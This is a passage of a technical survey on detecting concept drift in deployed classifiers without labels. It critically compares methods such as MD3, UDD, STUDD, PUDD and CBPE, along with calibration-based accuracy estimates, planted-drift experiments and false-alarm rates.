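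Žliobaitė (2010), in *Change with Delayed Labeling*, asked which changes are detectable before the labels arrive. The survey gives an adapted version of her answer:

| | Relation between inputs and labels changes | Relation stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Distribution of inputs changes** | important and observable | observable |
| **Distribution of inputs stays the same** | important and unobservable | no drift |

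"Important" here means that the change affects the decision rule, not necessarily accuracy. The arrival of group C changes the inputs but not the relation, so the table lists it as observable and not important, although it lowers accuracy by 16 points. That classification is reasonable for deciding whether to replace the classifier, since the old decision rule is still the best one, but it is wrong for an analyst judging how far to trust the output.

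A change in the relation can also leave the best decision rule unchanged. If the positive share of A falls from 90% to 60%, calling A positive is still the best choice, though accuracy drops to 75%. Nor does a change in the relation always lower accuracy, although Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' report states that real concept drift always lowers performance. If A becomes 80% positive and B becomes entirely negative, the relation has changed in both groups, but accuracy is still 90%.

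*Learning from Evolving Feature and Label Streams* (Krempl and Spiliopoulou, 2013) summarises Žliobaitė's condition for detection without labels: the change in the inputs has to be related to a change in the labels given the inputs. The main practical difficulty is that an alarm's value as evidence of harm depends on how often the two changes occur together.

Suppose, for example, that a stream goes through 100 changes, of which 20 are harmful. A trigger fires on 16 of the harmful changes and 32 of the 80 harmless ones. A third of its 48 alarms follow harmful changes, so an alarm raises the probability of harm from 20% to 33%. If the trigger instead fired on 64 of the harmless changes, it would fire on 80% of both kinds, and an alarm would leave the probability of harm at 20%. Estimating these frequencies for a real stream requires labels from past changes.

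Žliobaitė's own method was close to a score-shift trigger. According to Lindstrom, Mac Namee and Delany (2013), in *Drift Detection using Uncertainty Distribution Divergence*, it compared the class probabilities in a reference window with those in the current window and tested the difference statistically. Lindstrom and colleagues built their own trigger on a classifier's confidence scores. They acknowledge that it cannot detect the change when a user loses interest in a newsletter and starts to consider it spam. They rely on the expectation that real streams mix this kind of change with changes in the inputs, and report that the trigger coped with a real email dataset.

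In *PCA Feature Extraction for Change Detection in Multidimensional Unlabeled Data*, Kuncheva and Faithfull (2014) assume that changes likely to harm the classifier are detectable from unlabelled data, and that changes in the unlabelled distribution are "reasonably correlated" with classification error. These are empirical claims about a particular data stream, so they could be true of spam but false of network attacks.

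### Estimating accuracy from calibrated scores

Scores do carry information about accuracy if calibration survives the change. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier predicts "positive" for an input that scores s ≥ 0.5, and with calibrated scores that prediction is right with probability s. Below the threshold it predicts "negative" and is right with probability 1 − s. Both cases reduce to the same formula, so over the current stream

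expected accuracy = mean of max(s, 1 − s).

After A grows, every input contributes 0.9, so the estimate is 90%. After C arrives, 60% of the inputs contribute 0.9 and 40% contribute 0.5, so the estimate is 74%. Both estimates are correct, although the plain mean of the scores is misleading in both cases. But when half of A turns negative, every input still contributes 0.9, so the estimate stays at 90% while the true accuracy is 70%.

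Assis and Souza fed ADWIN the confidence measure max(s, 1 − s), which is 0.9 for a score of either 0.1 or 0.9. This is correct if the classifier is calibrated, because then only one in ten inputs that score 0.1 is an attack, but a wave of disguised attacks breaks that condition.

The same approach can estimate other measures, such as recall. Expected recall is the sum of the scores at or above the threshold divided by the sum of all scores. In alert screening, this estimate is extremely sensitive to small errors in the low scores. Suppose that 100 of a million alerts score 0.9 and the rest score 0.0001. The classifier should then catch 90 attacks and miss about 100, for a recall of 47%. If the true rate among the low-scoring alerts is 3 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, it misses about 300 and recall is 23%, while accuracy falls only from 99.99% to 99.97%. Even a random sample of 10,000 labelled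 low-scoring alerts would contain only one attack on average in the first case and three in the second, so it would often be too small to distinguish the two cases.

Calibration can also fail when the relation between inputs and labels has not changed. Suppose half of group A is of a type that is always positive and half is of a type that is positive 80% of the time. Together they are 90% positive, so the score of 0.9 is calibrated. If the second type replaces the first, A is only 80% positive and overall accuracy falls to 85%. This is pure covariate shift. A test on the raw inputs might detect it, but a score-shift trigger cannot, because the scores are unchanged. Covariate shift is certain to preserve calibration only if each score equals the true probability for its input, which is a much stronger property than being right on average.

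A different assumption can yield a different conclusion from the same scores. An operator observes that 80% of inputs now score 0.9. If the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged, 90% of the flagged inputs are positive, and 74% of all inputs. But perhaps it is prior shift, and the inputs within each class look the same as before. Recall is then still 90% and the false-positive rate still 10%. With π for the share of positives, the flagged share is

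0.8 = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π),

which gives π = 87.5%. About 98% of the flagged inputs are now positive. Both accounts fit the scores perfectly. Accuracy happens to be 90% on either account because the example is symmetrical, but in general that would differ too.

Software for estimating accuracy without labels has to make some assumption of this kind. An early example, mentioned by Lindstrom and colleagues, is Lewis's 1995 text-classification system, which estimated its own accuracy from class probabilities in order to notify an expert of problems. Solozobov writes that the main open-source method today is Confidence-Based Performance Estimation (CBPE), from the company NannyML. It computes expected accuracy, precision, recall and F1 from calibrated probabilities. Solozobov objects that CBPE becomes unreliable under concept drift, when the operator most needs it, and that it then typically overestimates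 performance. It can also underestimate performance. If all of A became positive, true accuracy would rise to 95% and the estimate would stay at 90%.

Other methods replace calibration with a different link between past and present:

- PRODEM, a system for card fraud that Solozobov describes, trains a second model to predict monthly degradation from signals that need no labels. It assumes that the signals which accompanied degradation in the past will accompany it in future.
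- "Drift mining", in Krempl and Spiliopoulou's account, uses historical labels to learn how changes in the inputs and changes in the relation have gone together. The system then updates the classifier from new unlabelled inputs, on the assumption that the pattern continues.
- A teacher–student detector, which the survey on delayed labels describes, trains a second model to imitate the deployed classifier and raises an alarm when the imitation gets worse. Both models see only inputs, so the argument about two identical streams applies here as well.

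Checking whether a classifier is still calibrated requires labels for the same reason that detecting concept drift does. Two streams can have the same scores when only one of them is calibrated. Stable scores are therefore not evidence of calibration, as the example of A shows, where the scores stay the same after half of A has turned negative.

Coarse information about labels, such as the total number of positives, sometimes helps detect a loss of accuracy. If scores are calibrated, their mean equals the share of positives. A bank that knows how many payments were fraudulent, but not which ones, could therefore compare the fraudulent share with the mean score. In the example where half of A turned negative, the bank would see a clear mismatch between a mean score of 50% and a positive share of 30%. But if A had become 70% positive and B 30%, the mean score would still match the share of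 positives, even though accuracy would be only 70%.

In some applications, half of the check is never possible. In lending, an example from Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' report, a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. Alert screening has a similar gap if analysts only look at alerts above the threshold. Their findings can show that the high scores are still calibrated, but the missed attacks are all among the low scores.

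### Is drift detection ill-posed?

Gower-Winter and colleagues argue more generally that drift detection is ill-posed because its result depends on the choice of windows, a problem they call the Window Dilemma. This objection would apply even if every label were available.

They define drift as a difference between the distributions at two moments, i and j. A detector has no access to those distributions, so it takes a window of past data, splits it at some point k and compares the two parts. If the stream changes continuously, each part mixes data from many distributions. In their illustration, the data are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean climbs from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. A split near the end describes the final distribution well but the initial one badly, and a split in the middle describes both badly.

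The illustration is weaker than it first appears, because every split shows a large rise. If the mean climbs steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 steps, a split at step 50 gives parts with means of 2.5 and 7.5, and a split at step 90 gives 4.5 and 9.5. The difference is 5 for every split, half the true difference between the two ends. The choice of split point k affects how well each part's mean describes its end. Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that a detector might well pick up this drift.

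Whether a stream has drifted depends on which periods are compared. Suppose group A makes up 60% of traffic on weekdays and 30% at weekends. A trigger that compares each day with the day before will fire every Saturday and every Monday, while one that compares each week with the week before will not fire. Both results are correct for the periods compared.

The best reply to the objection that change detection is ill-posed is to specify which change to test for. Whether the mean score was the same this week as last week is an ordinary statistical question, and a test can answer it with a known error rate if its assumptions hold. ADWIN's guarantees are of this type, since they make no claim about the distribution at a single moment. Kuncheva and Faithfull took a similar approach in 2014. They also called change detection ill-posed, because someone has to decide how large a difference counts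 as a change and in which features. In an X-ray image, for example, a hairline discrepancy may be important, but a monitor of the colour distribution would miss it. They proceeded by making assumptions, one of which was that the window sizes were fixed in advance.

Gower-Winter and colleagues also argue that detections are usually impossible to verify, because real streams come with no record of when their distribution changed. This is a serious problem for researchers who want to count correct detections on real data. It matters less to an operator who wants to know whether a classifier has degraded, because accuracy over a set period, such as the past week, can be estimated from a random sample of labels. If accuracy is 90%, 400 labels estimate it to within about three points. The choice of period still matters, since a monthly average can hide a bad day, but the operator can base it on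 how long they are willing to tolerate a failing classifier.

Their experiments test whether detectors are useful, not whether drift is well defined. They compared classifiers on 11 real or partly real streams, supplying the true labels throughout. Two of the detectors monitored errors and two monitored inputs. When all the forest-based classifiers had to learn in batches, a random forest retrained on a schedule had the best accuracy on all 11 streams. Adaptive Random Forest, which has built-in drift detectors, was less accurate.

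This comparison changes the learning algorithm along with the detector. With the same simple classifier throughout, one of the input-based detectors did better than resetting the classifier every 32 to 120 inputs. Its median rank among all the methods was 9, compared with 12 and 13 for scheduled resets with two types of classifier. However, such frequent resets are a weak baseline because they leave the classifier with very little data.

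Gower-Winter and colleagues still see a use for drift detection, but they want detectors to report where and how a stream has changed, not only that it has. A score-shift trigger could easily start by reporting which ranges of scores have gained or lost traffic. The operator could then distinguish the growth of group A from the arrival of group C, and see which inputs to label first.

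## Experiments with planted drift

Natural data streams have no record of when the data changed, so researchers plant drift themselves to count correct detections. Some generate artificial data and change the labelling rule partway through. Others scramble a few columns of a real dataset, and one widely used dataset contains recordings of flying insects made as experimenters changed the temperature. Knowing when the change happened lets researchers measure detection delays, false alarms and missed changes, and compare a label-free detector with one that receives every label.

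### Confidence and margins

Confidence Distribution Batch Detection (CDBD), the 2013 trigger by Lindstrom and colleagues, compares a histogram of the classifier's confidence values in the current batch with one from a reference batch. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two histograms match. If the share of low-confidence inputs rises from 10% to 20%, the divergence between two-bin histograms is about 0.04. Lindstrom and colleagues combined the test with active learning, in which the system chooses which inputs to have labelled, to reduce the number of labels needed on text streams.

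Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, objected that such detectors react to any change in confidence, even far from the decision boundary, where it rarely affects accuracy. Their alternative, Margin Density Drift Detection (MD3), counts only the inputs that the classifier is unsure about:

1. For each input, record 1 if it falls in the classifier's margin and 0 if not. For a support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes with a plane, the margin is a band on either side of the plane. For an ensemble of decision trees, it contains the inputs for which the two class probabilities differ by at most 0.5, which means scores from 0.25 to 0.75.
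2. Keep a running share of ones, MD_t = λ·MD_{t−1} + (1 − λ)·S_t, where S_t is the latest record and λ = (N − 1)/N. The batch size N was between 150 and 2,500.
3. Suspect drift when this share differs from its normal value by more than two standard deviations. Cross-validation on the training data supplies both numbers.
4. Request labels for the next N inputs. If accuracy has also fallen by more than two standard deviations, retrain on them. Otherwise discard them.

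The last step turns an alarm about scores into a test for degradation, but security analysts would need 83 to 167 hours to check one alarm with 500 labels, at 10 to 20 minutes per label. Accuracy is also a poor check when attacks are rare. If 1% of alerts are malicious and a classifier starts to miss all of them, its accuracy falls by only one percentage point.

To test MD3, Sethi and Kantardzic shuffled six public datasets and planted a change at the midpoint of each. They ranked the features by how informative each was about the class. In one version, they swapped values among the top quarter of features, for one class only, which lowered an unchanged classifier's accuracy by 9 to 40 points. In the other, they swapped values among the bottom quarter, which lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. They compared MD3 with a detector that tracks accuracy using every label, and with one that compares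 feature histograms by their Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions.

| Detector | Harmful drifts found | False alarms on those streams | Alarms on the harmless versions | Mean accuracy, harmful versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (never updated) | 0 of 6 | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| Accuracy, all labels | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 | 92.8% |
| MD3 with SVM | 6 of 6 | 1 | 0 | 91.8% |
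| MD3 with trees | 6 of 6 | 1 | 0 | 91.8% |
| Feature histograms | 6 of 6 | 6 | 12 | 91.9% |

The label-free detectors are almost tied on accuracy, but the feature-histogram detector raised 24 alarms in total, while each version of MD3 raised seven. Every alarm requires a batch of labels, so MD3 is clearly better here. MD3 also raised its alarms close to the change in most cases, though the tree version was late on two datasets. On one of these, a set of bank records, its accuracy ended four points below the SVM version's, which corresponds to the outdated classifier handling a few thousand extra inputs.

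MD3 can miss a drift that moves inputs all the way across the margin. In a two-dimensional example from Sethi and Kantardzic, both features shifted at once and the error rose by 50 points. The share of inputs in the margin changed by 5 points with an SVM and not at all with trees, because the misclassified inputs landed far from the boundary. They consider such drifts rare, but that seems optimistic in security, where an attacker who imitates legitimate traffic is trying to cause one.

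Sethi and Kantardzic compared margin density with mean uncertainty, a stand-in for detectors like CDBD, which they did not run. They shifted one class's values in more and more of the data's 20 features, five of which were irrelevant. The error did not change until 12 features had shifted, when it jumped by 50 points. Mean uncertainty began to move at 6 features and margin density at 11. They count the earlier movement as a source of false alarms. But if the features of a real stream drift one after another, an operator might well prefer the signal that leaves time to collect labels before the classifier fails.

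On four security streams with natural drift, MD3 came within about a point of the fully labelled detector's accuracy on average, while using 5% to 19% of the labels.

### Uncertainty and imitation

*Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty* (Baier, Schlör and colleagues, 2021) uses ADWIN to monitor a neural network's uncertainty. The method, Uncertainty Drift Detection (UDD), runs each input through the network 50 times, each time switching off a random 10% or 20% of the units in its hidden layers. It then averages the class probabilities and computes the entropy of the average. With two classes, the entropy is 1 bit for an average probability of 0.5 and 0.47 bits for 0.9. Like the confidence measure max(s, 1 − s), entropy is the same for 0.1 as for 0.9, so it also misses disguised attacks.

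The team planted harmful and harmless drifts in two artificial streams, and compared UDD with KSWIN, here applied to each input feature separately. (The first stream is a regression problem, for which UDD uses the variance of the 100 predictions instead of entropy.)

| Stream | Detector | Mean delay, in inputs | False alarms | Missed drifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | UDD | 133 | 0 | 0 |
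| Friedman | KSWIN | 66 | 17 | 0 |
| Mixed | UDD | 247 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | KSWIN | 50 | 11 | 0 |

UDD took longer but did not fire on the harmless drifts. This is good evidence that a signal from the model can filter out some irrelevant changes in the inputs. However, Baier and colleagues tuned both detectors on a validation period that contained one planted drift, and an operator would need a similar example from the past to do the same. Neither detector uses labels, so the test does not show how a label-based detector would have performed.

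The insect recordings allow that comparison. An optical sensor recorded six types of flying insect, and temperature changes altered the signals. Each retraining used labels for 1% of the stream. The table gives the Matthews correlation between predictions and true labels, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. The number of retrainings is in brackets.

| Temperature change | Never retrained | UDD | ADWIN on labelled errors |
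|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 0.452 (0) | 0.516 (9) | 0.497 (9) |
| Incremental | 0.052 (0) | 0.242 (4) | 0.251 (3) |
| Incremental with abrupt jumps | 0.292 (0) | 0.522 (22) | 0.516 (23) |
| Incremental, recurring | 0.114 (0) | 0.208 (10) | 0.239 (13) |

UDD did slightly better than ADWIN on two streams and slightly worse on the other two. It used 4% to 22% of the labels for retraining, while ADWIN needed all of them just to monitor errors. But three of the four UDD classifiers performed poorly or were barely better than one that was never retrained, so a well-timed alarm did not guarantee a good update.

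*STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) tested a teacher–student detector of the kind described earlier. The deployed classifier and the student that imitates it are both random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees. The system records whether the two predictions differ on each new input and monitors the disagreements with a Page–Hinkley test. After an alarm, it retrains both models on the latest 500 or 1,000 inputs.

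Of the 19 streams in the STUDD experiments, two had artificial drift. One was another insect stream with an abrupt change. Without updates, the classifier's kappa (agreement with the true labels beyond chance) was 0.56. With STUDD it was 0.79, the same as with a Page–Hinkley test on labelled errors, and both systems retrained once. The label-based test fired first, and the classifier under STUDD lost considerable accuracy before STUDD triggered retraining. A plain KS test on the deployed classifier's outputs also led to one retraining and a kappa of 0.79 or 0.80, depending on the reference window, so STUDD's student model brought no advantage on this stream.

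The other stream consisted of spoken digits, which earlier researchers had reordered by the speaker's gender to make the drift stronger. Neither STUDD nor the label-based test fired. The classifier had a kappa of 0.83 without updates and 0.84 with constant retraining. Updating would have gained almost nothing, so it would be wrong to count this as a missed drift. Over all 19 streams, most of them natural, STUDD used the fewest labels of the methods that update the classifier, but ranked lowest among them on kappa.

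### Why accuracy after retraining rewards frequent alarms

Many studies judge a detector by the accuracy of a classifier that the system retrains at each alarm, but frequent alarms tend to produce better classifiers, as Gower-Winter and colleagues noted. Assis and Souza illustrate the problem with a detector that fires on every input, which keeps the classifier up to date without detecting anything. In their simulations on ten streams, it had the best accuracy on nine. The near-tie between MD3 and the feature histograms is a milder case, since the extra alarms hardly affected accuracy but used far more labels.

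Their remedy is a measure called BAR, the harmonic mean of accuracy a and the share of labels not requested, 1 − r:

BAR = 2a(1 − r) / (a + 1 − r)

A classifier with 90% accuracy gets 0.85 if the system requests 20% of the labels and 0.18 if it requests 90%.

ADWIN-U runs ADWIN on the skewness or kurtosis of each input's features. In a test on a stream of star brightness curves with one known drift, it fired once, close to the change, and was the only detector without false alarms. The classifier reached 89.6% accuracy with the kurtosis version, compared with 86.6% when ADWIN used labels to track whether each prediction was correct, and 23.2% without updates. A KS test on every feature raised some false alarms but reached 91.6%.

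The results on an insect stream with five known temperature changes are harder to interpret. The label shares for ADWIN-U and the KS test in this table are calculated from the accuracy and BAR that Assis and Souza report.

| What triggers an update | Accuracy | Labels requested | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.9% | 0% | 0.70 |
| Every input | 74.6% | 100% | 0 |
| ADWIN on labelled hits and misses | 47.0% | 100% | 0 |
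| KS test on every feature | 72.3% | about 31% | 0.71 |
| ADWIN-U with kurtosis | 60.8% | about 60% | 0.49 |

ADWIN-U had the fewest false alarms on this stream and the KS test had many, but ADWIN-U used about twice as many labels as the KS test. After each alarm, ADWIN-U uses labels for the whole newer part of its window, which can be long, so the number of alarms is not a reliable measure of the number of labels used.

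Oddly, the classifier also did worse when it was updated at label-based ADWIN's alarms than when it was left alone. Assis and Souza suggest that errors can rise for reasons unrelated to drift, which would cause false detections. Alternatively, a prompt alarm may leave too few recent examples to train a classifier as good as the old one. If so, ADWIN-U's reported advantage over label-based ADWIN partly reflects the amount of training data after each alarm, and a fairer test would give every detector the same number of examples.

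BAR corrects the bias towards frequent alarms but introduces other biases. Any detector that monitors every label gets a BAR of zero, however accurate the classifier is. A classifier that is never updated gets the maximum score for labels, so on the insect stream an accuracy of 53.9% gives almost the same BAR as one of 72.3%. Over the ten streams, ADWIN-U with kurtosis had the best average rank on BAR and the classifier without updates came second, but the difference was not statistically significant. The classifier without updates had the higher mean BAR, at 0.574 to 0.553. Because BAR treats one point of accuracy as equivalent to one percent of the labels, it will often be highest when the classifier is never updated. Whether never updating is the right choice depends on how harmful errors are and how hard labels are to obtain, so reporting accuracy and labels separately is more informative.

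Cerqueira and colleagues do report them separately, but they count only the labels used for training. On the abrupt insect stream, they give the label-based test a label share of 19%, the same as STUDD, although it needed every label to monitor the errors. Assis and Souza would put that share at 100%. Neither convention is wrong if some labels arrive anyway, as in electricity pricing, where predictions can soon be checked against the market, but in alert screening someone has to pay for each label.

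The version of ADWIN-U closest to a score-shift trigger monitors the highest class probability. With one window per class, it ranked fourth of eleven signals on accuracy and last on BAR. These rankings are weak evidence against score-shift triggers in general, because eight of the ten streams had more than two classes and the highest probability does not distinguish between them.

### An uncertainty index that needs true labels

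Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, proposed a detector called PUDD, which could easily pass for another label-free method. It monitors an uncertainty index,

u = 1 − (the probability that the classifier gave to the true class).

Computing this index requires the true label. An input that scores 0.9 has an index of 0.1 if it is positive and 0.9 if it is negative. PUDD can therefore detect a change that doesn't affect the scores. In the earlier example, every score stayed the same when half of group A turned negative, but the index for that half would rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

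PUDD sorts the index values of correctly classified inputs into several bins and puts all the errors into one further bin. It then compares older and newer data with a chi-square test. The error rate is the share of inputs in the last bin, so any change in the error rate changes the histogram. The histogram can also change while the error rate stays the same, for example when the classifier is still right but its probability for the true class falls from 0.9 to 0.6. PUDD can therefore fire before errors increase, which error-based detectors cannot do.

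The experiments used artificial streams with planted drift, real streams and a set of images in which a simulated user's interests change. With continuously trained classifiers, some version of PUDD had the highest accuracy in 17 of 24 combinations of stream and classifier. The margins were sometimes small, such as 98.2% against 97.7% for ADWIN on one artificial stream. The experiments compared accuracy after retraining but did not report alarm counts or delays, so they have the flaw that Assis and Souza describe. This matters particularly for PUDD, which tries many ways of splitting the data and uses the smallest p-value without correcting for the number of tests. Because PUDD uses labels, its results support a richer way of using them but do not show that a detector can work without them.

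### Alarms scored against known changes

A more direct approach is to check each alarm against the planted changes. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* did this with two new detectors and several older ones.

The first new detector, CFPT, treats the deployed classifier's most confident predictions on a new batch as labels. It trains a second model on the original data, continues training it on the new batch, and raises an alarm if the model's performance during the two stages differs by more than a fixed amount. The second detector, TabAutoDrift, trains a neural network on the original labelled data twice, once from scratch and once after the network has learned the structure of the new inputs. It raises an alarm if the two runs differ enough.

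The planted drift consisted of new classes. In the main test, a classifier learned to recognise 10 locations from radio signal strength. Of 30 later batches, 10 contained readings from locations it had never seen, and those readings made up 10% to 55% of each of these batches. The second test used faults in wireless links, and 5 of its 8 batches contained unfamiliar faults.

| Detector | Locations: drifts found | Locations: false alarms | Links: drifts found | Links: false alarms |
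|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabAutoDrift | 9 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| CFPT | 8 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| DDM | 7 of 10 | 3 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 |
| ADWIN | 6 of 10 | 4 of 20 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 3 |

All of these detectors ran without new labels. ADWIN monitored the inputs, and DDM, which normally tracks errors, monitored one minus the classifier's confidence. The study therefore shows that the new methods did better than improvised label-free versions of the old ones. It does not compare them with label-based detection or test ADWIN on scores.

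The samples are also small. Finding three more drifts out of ten could easily be luck, and the test on links is too small to rank the detectors. The study summarises each detector with an F1 score, which combines the share of drifts found with the share of alarms that are correct. On the links data, a detector that fired on all eight batches would score 0.77, higher than DDM at 0.72 or ADWIN at 0.44 and close to TabAutoDrift at 0.80. So frequent alarms also lead to a high F1 score when most of the batches contain drift.

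Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles*, ran a larger comparison that did include label-based detectors. Their own detector assumes that a model's predictions are easier to change in regions where its training data provide little information. It splits each batch in half, flips the ensemble's predictions on both halves, and trains a separate copy of the ensemble on each half with the flipped predictions as labels. It then measures how often the members of each copy disagree with one another, and raises an alarm if a KS test shows that the pattern of disagreement differs between the copies.

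The artificial streams each had 90,000 inputs and five planted drifts. The table shows the mean delay, in inputs, for abrupt drifts, with the number of false alarms in brackets. It covers the six streams where results for trees can be compared with the others.

| Stream | Disagreement, trees | Disagreement, neural networks | ADWIN on labelled errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF2 | 2,840 (12) | 910 (4) | 1,533 (5) |
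| SEA0 | 2,025 (0) | 365 (1) | 320 (2) |
| SEA1 | 1,775 (6) | 980 (0) | 1,680 (0) |
| SEA2 | 2,275 (5) | 1,620 (1) | 1,750 (2) |
| Hyp0 | 1,400 (17) | 685 (1) | 190 (6) |
| Hyp1 | 2,000 (18) | 490 (0) | 360 (3) |

With trees, the detector was slower than ADWIN on all six streams and raised more false alarms on five, but it was competitive with neural networks as the classifier. Neves and colleagues attribute the difference to how streaming trees learn. These trees mostly add new branches and rarely revise old ones, so a short round of training on flipped labels changes their predictions little. The neural network results fit this explanation, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

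They conclude that disagreement among trees consistently does worse than loss-based detection, which holds for abrupt drift but is too strong for gradual drift. On gradual drift, the tree version was faster than ADWIN on five of the same six streams, though usually with more false alarms. On Hyp1, each method raised two false alarms, and the tree version detected the drift after 2,467 inputs, compared with 3,600 for ADWIN.

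The result does not apply directly to the alert classifier of Ndichu and colleagues. That classifier is also an ensemble of trees, but the team froze it after training, and its trigger uses the scores without training any copies. The disagreement experiment may also depend partly on labels, since the ensemble's current error determines how intensively it trains on each example.

The same study shows that a short delay can be misleading. OCDD, a detector that looks for outliers among the inputs, had a mean delay of 149 inputs on the abrupt SEA streams, shorter than ADWIN's on labelled errors. It also raised 190 false alarms on each stream. Neves and colleagues do not count alarms within 7,500 inputs after an abrupt drift as false. That leaves 52,500 inputs where an alarm can be false, so OCDD raised about one false alarm per 276 inputs. A detector that fired at that rate regardless of the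 data would have a mean delay of about 138 inputs.

In that table, the label D3 appears beside a citation of Sethi and Kantardzic's earlier work on margin density. D3 usually refers to a detector that trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. It is unclear which method produced the numbers, so they should not count as a later test of MD3.

### What planted drift cannot show about natural drift

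In planted experiments, researchers choose how often drift happens, and that choice largely determines how trustworthy an alarm looks. In the test with locations, ADWIN fired on 60% of the batches with drift and 20% of those without. A third of the batches had drift, so 6 of its 10 alarms were correct. If only one batch in a hundred had drift and ADWIN fired at the same rates, about 3% of its alarms would be correct. Only data from a real deployment can show how often harmful changes occur there.

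Experimenters also choose changes that are easy to detect. Sethi and Kantardzic's harmful drifts reduced accuracy by at least nine points and arrived all at once, so their experiment does not show whether MD3 would detect a slow loss of two points. Their planted drifts also change the inputs. Solozobov's card-fraud experiment included a change in the labels alone, and the label-free monitor inevitably failed to detect it. A high detection rate on other planted drifts does not show how many natural drifts change only the labels.

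Planting drift can also introduce artefacts. On the bank records, the classifier was right about 83% of the time before the change. With a detector that had every label, average accuracy over the whole stream was 89.4%, even though this includes the period before retraining. The task must therefore have been easier for the retrained classifier than for the original. Swapping columns for only one class probably made the scrambled pattern itself a clue to that class, whereas a new tactic by attackers is unlikely to provide such a clue.

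Researchers can also use the known drift points to tune their detectors. Neves and colleagues tuned all of theirs this way, using a weighted mix of detection accuracy, false alarms and delay. The comparison between methods is fair, but the results show roughly the best each method can do, and an operator without a record of past drifts will probably do worse.

Sethi and Kantardzic shuffled the data before planting drift, to make sure that the planted drift was the only drift in the stream. But shuffling also breaks up the bursts of near-identical inputs that can cause false alarms. A detector that raises no alarms on a shuffled stream may raise repeated alarms on the same data in their original order.

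## False alarms measured on streams without drift

A null stream contains no change, so every alarm on it is a statistical false alarm. Researchers usually make one by drawing inputs at random from a fixed collection. They run the trigger over many such streams and report either the share of streams with at least one alarm or the average run length, the mean number of observations between false alarms.

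The average run length is more useful to an operator than the share of streams with an alarm, because that share depends on stream length. If false alarms arrive at a steady rate and the average run length is 5,000 scores, about 10% of null streams with 500 scores will have a false alarm, as will practically all those with 50,000. A run length also converts easily into work for analysts. For a classifier that scores 100,000 alerts a day, a run length of 5,000 means 20 false alarms a day, or 1,000 wasted labels at fifty labels per alarm. To get only one false alarm a month, the operator needs a run length of about 3 million.

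Short experiments can't confirm a very low false-alarm rate. Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020), in *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*, suspected that many drift detectors had been tested on streams too short to be realistic. If a detector raises no alarms on forty streams of 500 scores without drift, its false-alarm rate could still be almost 9% per stream, which corresponds to an average run length of only about 5,400 scores.

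### How small rates add up

If a test has a false-alarm rate of α and an operator applies it to w independent windows, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)^w. With α at 5%, that is 79% after 30 daily tests.

The formula also applies to several signals tested at once. An operator who tests 14 input features every day at the 5% level has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm each day, if the features are independent. A score-shift trigger avoids this problem by testing only one number per input, but an operator who monitors a separate score stream for each of 14 customers has the same problem again.

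*Who Drifted* (2026) measured the effect of repeated testing in a system where one language model grades another's output. A rolling z-test, which checks whether the recent average is unusually far from normal, fired on 75% of no-drift streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A test designed for continuous monitoring fired on 3%.

The simplest correction for testing many signals is Bonferroni's, which divides α by the number of tests. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the documentation of a software library, explains that this is too strict when the features depend on one another. In the extreme case of 14 identical features, the actual false-alarm rate would be 0.36% instead of 5%, and the monitor would miss more real changes. The library also offers a less strict correction, which limits the expected fraction of alarms that are false.

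### Input monitors on quiet data

In an ICLR workshop paper, Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring with the Adult Income dataset (about 30,000 records and 14 features). Each day's batch was a random sample from the same data as the reference, so there was no drift. Singh tried batches of 50 to 500 records and repeated each setting with five random seeds. In a separate experiment, Singh gradually raised the ages in the data by up to 20 years to test whether the detectors would flag the change.

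The five detectors were the Population Stability Index (PSI), MMD, LSDD, the KS test and a second classifier trained to tell old records from new ones. PSI, common in credit scoring, sorts a feature's values into bins and adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) over the bins. MMD and LSDD compare the joint distribution of all the features.

| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, batch of 50 | Batch of 100 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 500 | Drift days detected, 20-year shift |
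|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 84% |
| Second classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 46% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0% |

PSI raised many false alarms on small batches because its usual threshold of 0.2 does not account for sampling noise. With ten bins and no change, the expected PSI is about 9 divided by the batch size. For a batch of 50 that is 0.18, so each feature has roughly a one in three chance of exceeding the threshold. With 14 features, an alarm is almost certain every day. For a batch of 200, the expected PSI falls to 0.045.

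KS, LSDD and MMD raised suspiciously few false alarms, with 37 in 4,500 simulated days across all batch sizes, a rate of 0.8%. A single test per day at the 5% level should give 1.5 false-alarm days in 30, and 14 uncorrected KS tests per day should give about 15. Singh also reports results with a Bonferroni correction, which used a threshold of about 0.7%, and in the detailed tables these are identical to the uncorrected results. Most likely, both sets used the corrected threshold. In that case, the study supports the warning about PSI but not its claim that the correction substantially reduced false alarms.

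MMD had very few false alarms on streams without drift, but it also failed to detect any of the planted shifts. Testing on streams without drift is therefore not enough to judge a detector's quality.

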